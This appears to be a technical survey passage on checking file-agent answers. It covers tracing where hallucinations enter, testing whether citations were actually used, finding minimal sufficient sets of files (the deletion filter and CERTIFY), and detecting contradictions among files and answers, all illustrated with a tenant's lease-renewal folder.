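To find out what made VeriTrail more accurate, Metropolitansky and Larson still traced claims through the intermediate texts but replaced the model's choice of sentences with a similarity search. They tested this hybrid on about a third of the claims. With 15 passages retrieved at each step, it scored better than the baseline on the news (77.7 against 72.2) but worse on the books (61.5 against 66.6). So on the books, VeriTrail detected more errors because a model chose the evidence. Tracing claims through the intermediate texts helps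 show where an error entered, but it doesn't always improve detection.

VeriTrail's results suggest that most errors enter before the final answer. Averaged over many versions of VeriTrail, the final step accounted for 32% of the unsupported claims it caught about books and 22% of those about news. For news, the most common source was GraphRAG's reports on groups of people and things, at 41%.

These percentages are uncertain because nobody labelled where the errors really arose. Metropolitansky and Larson compared versions of VeriTrail and found that they broadly agreed on which stages produced the most errors, but the versions could all share the same bias. *AgentHallu* (2026) is a benchmark that scores methods on whether they find the step responsible for a hallucination in an agent's run.

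VeriTrail's mistakes are also relevant to file agents. In one case, the checking model selected a line about a fall in Nike's clothing sales but missed the heading "North America" several lines above, so it rejected a correct claim about that region. A spreadsheet row without its column headers could cause the same mistake. In another case, the model accepted the claim that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants". The articles named Alphabet and Oracle but didn't describe them as giants, so the model probably relied on its training for that part.

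A file agent that keeps everything it reads in one context has a simple graph, because every text is a direct input to the answer. VeriTrail would then add little to an ordinary support check. It becomes more useful when the agent replaces old tool results with a summary, or when helper agents read the files and report back. The surrounding software has to save each summary with the texts it was made from. A trace that records the full input of every model call already contains both.

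### Citations chosen after the answer

VeriTrail's path shows how a claim could have come from the files, but it doesn't prove that the model used the evidence on that path. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the model used the evidence it cites.

In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. The output is identical whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it and found a supporting citation afterwards, so you can't tell which happened by inspecting the answer and the document.

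Changing the documents and asking again can. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from their definition:

- If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should give a different answer or rely on other evidence.
- If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

They tested the second prediction on Command R+, Cohere's model for answering from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from each answer, added it to a different document, and asked again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

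The 55% is hard to interpret without a control. A document that the model has already cited for one statement will probably appear among its citations again, with or without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan showed how much this matters in their September 2026 reproduction with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On one set of questions, the model cited such a document in 58 of 69 cases after they had planted words in it, which sounds alarming. But without the planted words, it cited the document in all 69. They therefore measure the effect of planting as a difference:

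effect = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The control rate is essentially zero for a passage that the answer didn't cite, because removing the planted words restores the original text and the model always gave the same output for the same input. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate for passages swapped in from unrelated questions. When those passages contained no planted words, the model cited them in only 0.2% of cases.

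They then compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. That training rewards an agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which planting words in an uncited passage moved the citation to that passage.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
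| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The original model's rate was about one citation in seven on two of the three Wikipedia sets and about one in eleven on the third, QAMPARI. Training produced no statistically clear improvement, and the only clear difference was that R-Search did worse than the original model on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, but could have missed a smaller one. The training likely didn't help because an agent earns the same reward whichever passage it cites.

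The agents in this test received five fixed passages and couldn't search for themselves, so the result may not hold when they choose what to read. The moved citations may also have a more charitable explanation. The model was instructed to answer from the passages, and after planting, the cited passage does contain the words of the answer, so the model may have been following its instructions clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan didn't examine cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

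*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studied how an 8-billion-parameter model produces citations internally by giving it each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one of similar structure. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report in *Cited but Unused* that this study found the model produces citations in parallel with the answer, using shallow rules. This is consistent with how easily a few copied words can move a citation.

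### Changing the fact in the file

Abbas and colleagues tested the other prediction, that an answer should follow a change in its source. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number and had answered from memory if it gave the original. They discarded most unclear cases.

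Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory rather than the passages. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether this trend continues in the much larger models behind current products. In the four larger models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

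The test is easy to get wrong. At first, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from memory (%) | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from memory (%) |
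|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the small changes give the fairest estimate. About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers gave the false value along with the value from its training and a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. For a user whose contract contains a typo, that warning would be the most useful response.

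They conclude that support checks can't detect answers from memory. This must be true in ordinary use, because the file and the model's memory agree and the citation supports the claim either way. Their experiment is weaker evidence. Four small entailment models did little better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims from the file, but the test passages had been altered so that they no longer contained the remembered number. A simple search for that number would have separated most cases, so the result mainly shows that these models miss changed numbers.

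Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the number with and without the passages gave a better signal, but at least 55% of the flags were still wrong at every setting. The signal shows whether a model can produce a number without the passages, not whether it used them in its answer. For 220 claims, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original number without any passages, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of them. The method also needs token probabilities both with and without the files, which the leading commercial models don't provide.

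Another option is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. Removal can mislead when files overlap. Both lease.pdf and notes.txt contain the $1,800 deposit, so removing either one might leave the draft unchanged even if the agent had used it.

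To test the end date, a developer could copy the tenant's folder, change the date in renewal.pdf to 30 November 2027, and run the agent again. An agent that read the date would report the new one, while an agent that assumed a one-year renewal would still answer 31 August. The developer would have to change every copy of the date, including any in file names or saved summaries. An agent's answers can vary between runs, so the developer would also need to repeat the run a few times on the unaltered folder as a control.

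### When the origin matters

A reader with one question may not need to know where the answer came from. The tenant can open renewal.pdf, see 31 August 2027, and rely on that date even if the agent guessed it. Requiring proof of origin would also reject some useful answers. There could be many of these, since the most accurate system in HippoCamp often answered correctly without returning the expected files.

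Wallat and colleagues argue that a claim's origin matters more in law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether they support an answer. Such a reader relies partly on the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. A post-rationalised citation misleads that reader, because the model produced the answer without using the document and added the citation afterwards.

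Knowing where a claim came from also helps predict what the agent will do when the files change. If the landlord sends a six-month renewal, an agent that reads the date will probably still be right, but one that assumes a one-year term will be wrong. A working support check would catch that error, but the developer would prefer to know about the assumption before it affects a user.

Following the file doesn't guarantee a true answer either. After Abbas and colleagues altered the passages about the first iPhone, one model reported that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The answer came from the passages, as the test requires, but it was wrong by 40 years.

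Altering files and rerunning the agent is slow, so it suits testing before release better than checking each answer. A letting agency that plans to use an agent on 500 renewals could first alter the dates in a sample of them and see whether the agent's answers change to match.

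## Finding the smallest set of files that supports the answer

The tenant's folder contains four files, but the correct answer ($2,000 and 31 August 2027) needs only two of them. A final check can test which files the answer depends on and show the user only those. HippoCamp calls for agents to back their answers with such a minimal set.

### Sufficient, minimal and smallest sets

A set of files is sufficient if together they establish every part of the answer. The tenant's answer depends on the original deposit of $1,800, the increase of $200 and the new end date. The whole folder is sufficient, and so are lease.pdf and renewal.pdf on their own. But renewal.pdf alone is not sufficient, because it gives the increase but not the original deposit.

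A minimal set is a sufficient set with nothing to spare. For a set of files S:

S is minimal if S is sufficient and, for every file f in S, S without f is not sufficient

The smallest sufficient set of files is always minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than the smallest one. Suppose the landlord had also sent an email confirming a deposit of $2,000 and an end date of 31 August 2027. The email would be sufficient by itself, so it would be the smallest set. But lease.pdf and renewal.pdf would still form a minimal set, because neither is sufficient without the other.

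A minimal set is also much easier to find than the smallest set, because it takes only one test per file. The obvious way to be sure of the smallest set is to test single files, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on, and twenty files have over a million possible subsets.

### The deletion filter

The usual method for finding a minimal set is the deletion filter:

1. Start with a sufficient set and put its files in some order.
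2. Take out the next file and test whether the remaining files are still sufficient.
3. If they are, leave the file out for good. If they aren't, put it back.
4. Stop after trying each file once.

This is what happens with the tenant's files in the order lease, renewal, notes, listing:

| File tried | Files that remain | Still sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lease.pdf | renewal.pdf, notes.txt, listing.pdf | Yes, because notes.txt also gives $1,800 | Drop |
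| renewal.pdf | notes.txt, listing.pdf | No, the increase and the new end date are missing | Keep |
| notes.txt | renewal.pdf, listing.pdf | No, the original deposit is missing | Keep |
| listing.pdf | renewal.pdf, notes.txt | Yes | Drop |

The filter returns renewal.pdf and notes.txt, and drops the signed lease. If it processes the files in the opposite order, it returns the signed lease and renewal.pdf, and drops the listing and notes.txt. Both results are minimal and contain two files, so asking for the fewest files wouldn't determine which to choose either.

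In a dispute with the landlord, the tenant would much rather have the signed lease than a private note. The developer can build in this preference by having the filter try removing the least reliable files first, so that it drops a note whenever an agreement gives the same fact. A stricter sufficiency test could also exclude notes as evidence of what a contract requires.

A single pass is enough if adding a file never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The filter keeps a file when the set is insufficient without it, and dropping other files later can't make that file unnecessary. Contracts can break this condition. For example, lease.pdf alone seems to establish that the deposit is $1,800, but it no longer does once renewal.pdf is added.

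The method is older than language models. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, cite a 1991 paper on finding small groups of conflicting constraints in linear programs. They also connect minimal sets to why-provenance in database research, which records the stored facts that produce each query result, and to minimal evidence groups in fact-checking research. These groups are sets of passages that together settle a claim but would not if any passage were removed.

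Real claims often have more than one minimal set. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. The claims from one dataset had an average of 4.9 sufficient sets each, those from another had 2.1, and those from the third had one. A benchmark that accepts only one set can therefore penalize good evidence. If the annotators listed lease.pdf and renewal.pdf, and an agent cited notes.txt and renewal.pdf, its retrieval F1 would be 50% even if its files also supported the answer.

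### Why fewer files might mean fewer errors

Dropping files after the agent has answered doesn't change the answer, so it can prevent errors only if a later step uses the smaller set.

The model can write the answer again using only the smallest set of files that supports it. Because that set leaves out listing.pdf, the model can't take the $2,400 figure from that file by mistake.

Building the set can also reveal a missing fact, so the software can search again or withhold the answer. A list with one row for each fact the answer needs would have an empty row for the renewal if that document were missing, even if ten other documents about the flat made the evidence look sufficient.

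Finally, a person can read the set. A tenant is more likely to check two short passages than four whole files.

### How CERTIFY builds a set

Zhang and Sun's system, CERTIFY (October 2026), builds a minimal set while it searches. One of its test questions asks which of two films has the director who was born later, *Je Fais Le Mort* or *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*. CERTIFY handles it as follows:

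1. **Requirements.** A language model receives only the question and splits it into single facts. Here there are four facts to look up (the director of each film and each director's date of birth) and one comparison to compute. A requirement can refer to an earlier answer, as in "When was #1 born?"
2. **Search.** For each lookup, the software fills in what it has already found ("When was Jean-Paul Salomé born?") and searches with that text. It fetches 5 passages, then 5 more, then 10 more, and stops after the first round in which a passage states an answer. The model reads each passage separately and returns either a short answer or nothing.
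3. **Choice of value.** If passages give different answers, CERTIFY takes the one that most passages state. In a tie, it takes the one it found first.
4. **Horn closure.** Ordinary software works out whether the answer follows from the facts found.
5. **Entity check.** CERTIFY checks that each fact is about the right person or thing. A passage passes if every word of its page title appears in the filled-in requirement. If no supporting passage passes, the model rereads up to two of them and judges whether either gives the value for exactly the entity in the requirement.
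6. **Certificate or abstention.** If everything passes, the deletion filter removes surplus passages. The remaining passages and the steps from them to the answer make up the certificate, and the model answers from it. Otherwise, CERTIFY abstains and names the missing requirement.

The Horn closure in step 4 uses rules that say which facts together establish another fact. The tenant's deposit needs one such rule:

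"the original deposit is $1,800" and "the renewal adds $200" → "the current deposit is $2,000"

The software starts with the facts that the passages state. Whenever it has every fact on the left of a rule, it adds the fact on the right, and it repeats this until nothing new appears. The resulting set of facts is called the closure, and the passages are sufficient if it contains the answer. The rule adds the $2,000 when the software has both agreements. If it has only lease.pdf, the rule can't apply, so the closure doesn't contain the answer, and the software can report that the increase is missing.

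Joining the two facts in one rule is important. Many systems instead store facts as a network, with a separate arrow from each fact to the conclusion. Zhang and Sun prove that software with only those arrows can't distinguish "both facts are necessary" from "either fact is enough". In logs from text-adventure games, where the exact rules are known, they deleted an action that a later action depended on. A check that followed the arrows still accepted the later action in 84.2% of cases, or 17.2% if the arrows also recorded time, while the closure never accepted it.

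The certificate for the film question contains four passages, which show that Salomé, who directed *Je Fais Le Mort*, was born in 1960 and the other director in 1899. When Zhang and Sun deleted the evidence for Salomé's date of birth, CERTIFY abstained and identified that date as the missing fact, while three other systems answered anyway. Zhang and Sun took this example from questions CERTIFY had handled correctly, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well the method works.

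### What the guarantee depends on

Zhang and Sun prove that CERTIFY's set is sufficient and minimal under three assumptions:

- The search finds all the passages that the answer needs.
- The requirements are the right ones for the question.
- The model reads every passage correctly, and each lookup has only one true value.

The set is also the only minimal one if there is just one way to derive the answer and each fact appears in just one passage. The tenant's folder doesn't meet the second condition, because two files include the $1,800 figure.

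How often the assumptions hold depends on the questions. The search found the needed passages for 95.1% of questions in one test set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 52.8% in another, MuSiQue. In an audit of passages that had passed the title test, the model had read 96.7% correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.7% on MuSiQue.

The requirements seem to be less of a problem on these questions, since CERTIFY's decisions were about as accurate with the model's requirements as with ones from the datasets' own annotations. But the wording of these questions usually shows which facts they need. The tenant's question doesn't mention an increase, and a model that hasn't opened the folder can't know about one. It might write a single requirement, "What deposit does the tenant's current lease require?" Both lease.pdf and notes.txt seem to give $1,800 as the answer. CERTIFY could then issue a certificate for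 the wrong deposit even if every later step is correct.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the certificate shows only that the passages state the required facts, not that those facts are true.

### Answers from the certificate

Zhang and Sun tested CERTIFY on 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, three sets of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages. For the questions that CERTIFY answered, they compared answers based on the certificate with answers based on all the passages the search found, an average of 13 to 20 per question.

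| Model | Correct from the certificate (%) | Correct from all passages found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.5 | 73.5 |

The improvement is large for all three models. It comes partly from having less text and partly from the certificate giving the model the value found for each requirement, which leaves much less to work out. Zhang and Sun therefore ran a control in which the 8-billion-parameter model saw only the passages, without those values, for 661 answers where no passage had given a competing value. The model got 74.0% right from the certificate's passages and 59.3% from all the passages.

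This difference of about 15 points is the clearest evidence that removing unnecessary passages reduces errors. The model got only 21.8% right when given the same number of passages from an ordinary search, so a small set helps only if it contains the right passages.

### Declining when evidence is missing

Zhang and Sun also made an unanswerable twin of each question by deleting the passages that state one of the facts it needs. They then searched the remaining collection for other statements of that fact and deleted those too. A good system answers the original question correctly and declines the twin. The score gives equal weight to both:

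decision accuracy = (share of originals answered correctly + share of twins declined) ÷ 2

A system that always declines scores 50%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CERTIFY scored 78.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 71.6% on HotpotQA and 60.4% on MuSiQue. Most of the 11 comparison systems scored below 50% on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, because they answered too many twins or got too many originals wrong. Search-R1, for example, answered 90.4% of the twins on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 8.2% for CERTIFY.

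When CERTIFY abstained and Zhang and Sun could trace the deleted fact, it correctly identified the missing requirement 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice. An agent could use the identified requirement to search again, or to tell the tenant that it found the original deposit but no renewal.

A much simpler method decides about as accurately as CERTIFY. Zhang and Sun gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the question and all the passages CERTIFY had found, and asked for a single label indicating whether they were sufficient. When they used this label for the decision and the certificate for the answer, decision accuracy was within 0.3 points of CERTIFY's. The certificate's main advantages over the label are therefore that it gives better answers and identifies gaps in the evidence.

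Another comparison suggests that matching passages to requirements matters more than the logic that follows. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% when it judged sufficiency from the passages and the list of requirements. It scored 75.8% when it had a table of the values found for each requirement, close to the closure's 78.7%. On MuSiQue, it scored 61.0% with the table, level with the closure. For many file questions, a final check may require only a table with one row per needed fact.

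### The cost in lost answers

Because CERTIFY is cautious, it answered only 30.8% of MuSiQue's answerable questions correctly, compared with 47.2% for Search-R1. However, 74.5% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 51.9% for Search-R1. Much of the shortfall in correct answers comes from searches that missed a needed passage. The entity check also blocks some good answers, because MuSiQue's facts are often on pages whose titles don't name the subject.

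The better system depends on how many questions have no answer in the files. The decision scores assume that half the questions are unanswerable. Zhang and Sun calculate that CERTIFY beats Search-R1 only if at least 19% of questions are unanswerable on MuSiQue, or at least 1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These thresholds treat a wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad, but a tenant about to transfer money might prefer an unnecessary refusal to a wrong answer.

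CERTIFY also made about 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with four for Search-R1. In most of CERTIFY's calls, the model read one passage for one requirement.

The results may not carry over to personal files. A Wikipedia title usually names what the page is about, but a file name often doesn't. If software used file names as titles, lease.pdf would pass the title test for any question containing the word "lease", even if it was the lease for another flat, and notes.txt would usually fail. A check for personal files would have to compare the address and the parties instead.

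### When a model decides that the evidence is enough

The deletion filter can use any sufficiency test, including a language model's judgment. Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) tried this in *MiniVer-V* on 195 claims about short videos. Each claim had about 28 items of evidence on average, made up of descriptions of video frames, pieces of the transcript, and web search results. Their method adds items one at a time, starting with the most relevant, until a model judges that the evidence is enough for a confident verdict. If ten items aren't enough, it returns "insufficient". Otherwise, it tries removing each item, as the deletion filter does.

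With Claude Sonnet 4, the method used 4.5 items per claim and scored a macro F1 of 0.510, averaged over the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The same model scored 0.518 with nearly all the evidence. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the smaller set reduced the amount of evidence the model had to read but didn't make its verdicts more accurate. A smaller set did help in Zhang and Sun's test. It didn't here, possibly because the model received at most 150 characters of each item, so even the full evidence was short.

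The model was also poor at recognising missing evidence. The method returned "insufficient" for only 39% of the claims that deserved it, though this was nearly double the 20% without the abstention step. A weaker judge can also produce a small set because it stops too early. Qwen2.5-72B stopped after a single item for 60% of claims, compared with 17% for Claude, and its verdicts were clearly worse than when it had all the evidence. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse verdicts to early stopping. They also note that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

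*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions from records of past conversations. In one example, a user asks how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. The agent needs the records of the order on 5 February and the arrival on 10 February. The search returned the order and several other memories about photography, but the arrival ranked too low to be included. The agent answered with something about selling an old tripod.

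Every record in that set was relevant, but the set wasn't sufficient. Checking only whether a search found at least one needed record misses this problem. On 500 questions, one memory system found such a record more often than another (82.2% against 64.8%), but a language model given the correct answers rated its sets sufficient less often (38% against 48%).

Their own method lists what the question requires and has a model choose the smallest set of records that covers it. This alone gave correct answers 70.4% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% of the best existing system in the test. The model can only choose from records already found, and accuracy rose to 82.2% when the method also searched for records it hadn't yet seen.

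Li and colleagues' method stops after a fixed number of searches instead of letting a model decide when to stop. When people checked estimates of whether the evidence was sufficient, the estimates made without the correct answer were too unreliable to guide that decision. A file agent could follow the same rule and make a few extra searches even when its evidence looks complete, which would give it another chance to find renewal.pdf.

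### Ranking the evidence for a reader

If the set is for a human reader, the software doesn't have to decide exactly where the set should end. Alt and colleagues propose ranking all the evidence so that a sufficient set comes as early as possible, and letting readers stop when satisfied.

The paper's example is the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. One sentence says the album is by Forevermore, and another says Forevermore was formed in Indianapolis, so together they refute the claim. A third sentence also names the band, so it could replace the first. A ranking should put either pair at the top and the remaining sentence lower down.

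The best rankings came from a model that picked one sentence at a time, taking into account what it had already picked. With GPT-4o, this put a complete set in the earliest possible position for 62.9% of claims, compared with 56.2% when the model ranked everything at once. Alt and colleagues also scored each ranking by how much unnecessary reading it caused:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + number of extra sentences before the reader has a sufficient set)

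The average was 0.94 for claims that needed one sentence but only 0.51 for those that needed three or more. Answers that depend on several files are therefore the hardest to rank well, and readers need the most help with them.

Five computer science students then checked 100 claims, using either the ranking or a set chosen by an existing selection method.

| Result | Ranked evidence | Fixed set |
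|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (%) | 94 | 74 |
| Wrong decisions (%) | 1 | 3 |
| Undecided (%) | 5 | 23 |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the difference comes from claims that readers of the fixed set couldn't decide, probably because a needed sentence was missing and they had no way to see more. The smallest sufficient sets averaged 1.88 sentences, so the fixed sets were about twice as long as necessary and still often insufficient. The study therefore shows that a badly chosen set is a problem, but not how readers would do with a minimal one.

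The software could show the tenant the relevant lines of the two agreements first, with the note and the listing below them. This would keep the reading short without hiding the other files.

### What a minimal set leaves out

By definition, a minimal set excludes any file that only confirms what another file already establishes, even though such a file can help catch errors. If text recognition misreads the increase in renewal.pdf, for example, a bank record of a $200 transfer would reveal the mistake. But until someone notices the mistake, the bank record looks redundant, and the deletion filter may drop it.

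Losing files that contradict the answer is more serious. Suppose the software runs the filter on the draft's wrong claim that the deposit is $1,800, and checks only whether the remaining files support it. Going through the files in their original order, the filter drops lease.pdf because notes.txt gives the same figure. It then drops renewal.pdf, which the claim doesn't need, and finally listing.pdf. Only notes.txt, which is outdated, remains as evidence for the wrong deposit, and the filter has removed the file that disproves it.

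Under an optional rule for conflicting values, CERTIFY abstains if at least as many passages give a rival value as give the chosen one. The count includes all the passages found, not just those in the certificate. Zhang and Sun switched this rule off for the main results because CERTIFY decided more accurately without it on a separate set of questions. That may be reasonable for Wikipedia, where a date of birth has one true value and a rival is often a misreading. But in a folder of contracts, two values may both be genuine, with the later one replacing the earlier.

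For the tenant's end date, one file gives 31 August 2026 and another gives 31 August 2027, so the two values tie. With the rule on, CERTIFY should abstain. With it off, CERTIFY would take whichever date it found first. Neither setting accounts for the fact that a renewal overrides a lease. The rule also counts passages regardless of age, so the old note would count as a second vote for $1,800.

CERTIFY's published settings would probably miss the tie. To allow for differences in wording, CERTIFY treats two values as the same if their words overlap with an F1 of at least 0.6. The two dates share two of their three words, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so CERTIFY would count them as one value and keep the version it found first. For leases and invoices, software needs to compare dates and amounts exactly.

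A minimal set also leaves out the work of ruling things out. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, tested agents that look for the cause of errors in databases. In their main example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The benchmark has an accepted path of evidence for each error and measures how closely the agent kept to it:

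evidence precision = inspected items on the accepted path ÷ all inspected items

In a pilot with models from the GPT-5 family, average precision was between 0.43 and 0.50, depending on the harness, so at least half of what these agents typically inspected was off the path. Kwok and colleagues point out that this can be sound work, because a careful investigator may open a misleading item to rule it out. There may also be other valid paths that the benchmark doesn't accept. An agent that opens listing.pdf and finds that it describes another flat has done something useful, even though the answer doesn't depend on that file. Rewarding agents for opening only the minimal set would discourage such checks.

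Kwok and colleagues also describe a more demanding minimal set, the smallest one that distinguishes the true cause from every plausible alternative. For the tenant's deposit, the set would have to show why the answer is $2,000 and why it isn't $1,800 or $2,400. It would include renewal.pdf because of the $1,800 figure and listing.pdf because of the $2,400 figure. The benchmark's reported scores use the simpler accepted path, so they don't measure how well agents would find such a set.

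Whichever definition a developer chooses, the software should check everything the agent found for conflicts before it reduces the set of files. It should also keep a list of the files it drops so that a user can open them.

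## Finding contradictions in the answer and among the files

A contradiction check tests whether a group of statements can all be true together. The statements can come from the answer, the files, or text that the agent received earlier. Different values don't always contradict each other. For example, a deposit of $1,800 in lease.pdf and one of $2,400 in listing.pdf can both be right if the files describe different flats.

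*Beyond Correctness* (2026), which sets out rules for grading model answers, counts two claims as a hard contradiction only if they can't both be true and they concern the same object, under the same conditions, at the same time and in the same measure. They don't count if the answer withdraws one of them or presents it as an alternative.

### Four comparisons

A final check can look for contradictions in four ways.

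| Comparison | What goes in | Test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with claim | All the claims in the answer | Look for claims that can't all be true | An answer that is consistent but wrong |
| Answer with cited evidence | Each claim and its cited passage | Run the support check | Contrary evidence in files that the claim doesn't cite |
| File with file | Statements from every file found | Compare statements about the same thing | Files the search didn't find, and errors that all the files share |
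| Answer with earlier observations | Each claim and the recorded tool results | Search the record for results about the same thing | Files the agent never opened, and text it received in garbled form |

**Claim with claim.** In an example from *Beyond Correctness*, an answer first calls an artefact a bronze *zun* and later a bronze *ding*, which is a different kind of vessel. *TVIR* (2026) applies a similar test to research reports but makes an exception if the report explains the difference. The tenant's agent could therefore write that the deposit was $1,800 under the original lease and has been $2,000 since the renewal. *ReportLogic* (2026) found details in long reports that were plausible in their own section but broke a limit that applied to the whole document. For example, a report might allot $500 in each of three sections when the total budget is $1,000. The tenant's draft passes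 this comparison, because a deposit of $1,800 doesn't conflict with an end date in 2027.

**Comparing the answer with its cited evidence** is the support check described earlier. The draft can pass this check because the cited line in lease.pdf gives $1,800.

Comparing the files with each other doesn't require an answer, so the software can do it as soon as the agent has found some files. It would reveal that lease.pdf and renewal.pdf give different end dates. This conflict shows that the agent had to choose between two dates, but not whether the draft is wrong.

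**Conflicts between the answer and earlier observations.** The tenant's agent had opened renewal.pdf, so its tool results included the $200 increase when it wrote $1,800. To find this conflict, the software needs the original text of those results, because a summary may have left out the increase. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, a system that keeps every message and tool result word for word in a log outside the model's context. The agent writes short programs to search the log.

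On a benchmark with conversation histories of 10 million tokens, Scroll scored 88.1 out of 100 on questions that involve contradictory statements. Three other memory systems scored between 32.5 and 58.8, but they used different language models, so the comparison is rough. A controlled test gives better evidence for keeping the original text. When Lin and colleagues replaced the log with summaries, Scroll's score across all question types fell from 73.1 to 19.9.

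### Pairs and larger groups

The simplest method compares every statement with every other one. For n statements, the number of pairs is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, calculate that 20 retrieved documents make 190 pairs, which they consider too many to check with a language model while a user waits. Comparing single statements instead of whole documents can require many more checks, because 100 statements make 4,950 pairs.

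False alarms also accumulate as the number of pairs grows. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 85% of collections with 190 consistent pairs. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) makes the same objection to checking in pairs, since a larger set is more likely to be judged inconsistent because of one mistaken flag.

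Checking statements two at a time can also miss a contradiction. Song and colleagues give an example with three statements about a train. It arrives at either 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't.

The tenant's deposit has the same structure:

- lease.pdf: the original deposit was $1,800.
- renewal.pdf: the renewal raised the deposit by $200.
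- The draft: the deposit is now $1,800.

The draft is consistent with the renewal if the original deposit was $1,600, and with the lease if nobody changed the deposit. Only the three statements together show that the draft is wrong, assuming nothing else changed the deposit. A checker that compared only two statements at a time could judge every pair correctly and still accept $1,800.

Checking every group of three would be even more expensive, since 20 documents make 1,140 such groups. Song and colleagues instead trained a small model to give one score to a whole set of statements, with low scores for consistent sets. For each consistent set C and a similar inconsistent set I, the training tries to reduce this loss to zero:

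loss = the larger of 0 and (score of C − score of I + margin)

The loss reaches zero when the inconsistent set scores higher by at least the margin. The trained model outperformed GPT-4o at recognising inconsistent sets. But the sets contained short sentences and question-answer pairs, which are much easier to compare than pages of a contract.

Gokul and colleagues gave whole groups of documents to four language models from 2024 and asked whether each group contained a contradiction. The researchers had inserted the contradictions themselves. The best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, was right in 95% of the cases it flagged but found only 57% of the contradictions. Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find, and one model caught 89% of them. The models had the most trouble with contradictions within a single document, and none caught more than 46% of those.

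Gokul and colleagues' results for contradictions among three documents are doubtful. Human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 such examples. The researchers take this as a sign that the conflicts are subtle, but some may not be conflicts at all. In one published example, the first two documents are identical, so the third can't make them incompatible.

When the conflict depends on arithmetic, ordinary software can apply the addition rule from the previous section, then compare the result, $2,000, with the draft's $1,800 as a single pair.

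### Choosing which statements to compare

Two statements can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, so software can skip most pairs. It first extracts from each statement the entity (what it describes), the attribute (which property it gives), the value, and the date or period the value applies to.

| File | Entity | Attribute | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
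| lease.pdf | The tenant's flat | Deposit | $1,800 | Original lease |
| lease.pdf | The tenant's flat | End date | 31 August 2026 | Original lease |
| renewal.pdf | The tenant's flat | Deposit | $200 more | From the renewal |
| renewal.pdf | The tenant's flat | End date | 31 August 2027 | From the renewal |
| notes.txt | The tenant's flat | Deposit | $1,800 | Before the renewal |
| listing.pdf | Another flat | Deposit | $2,400 | Unknown |

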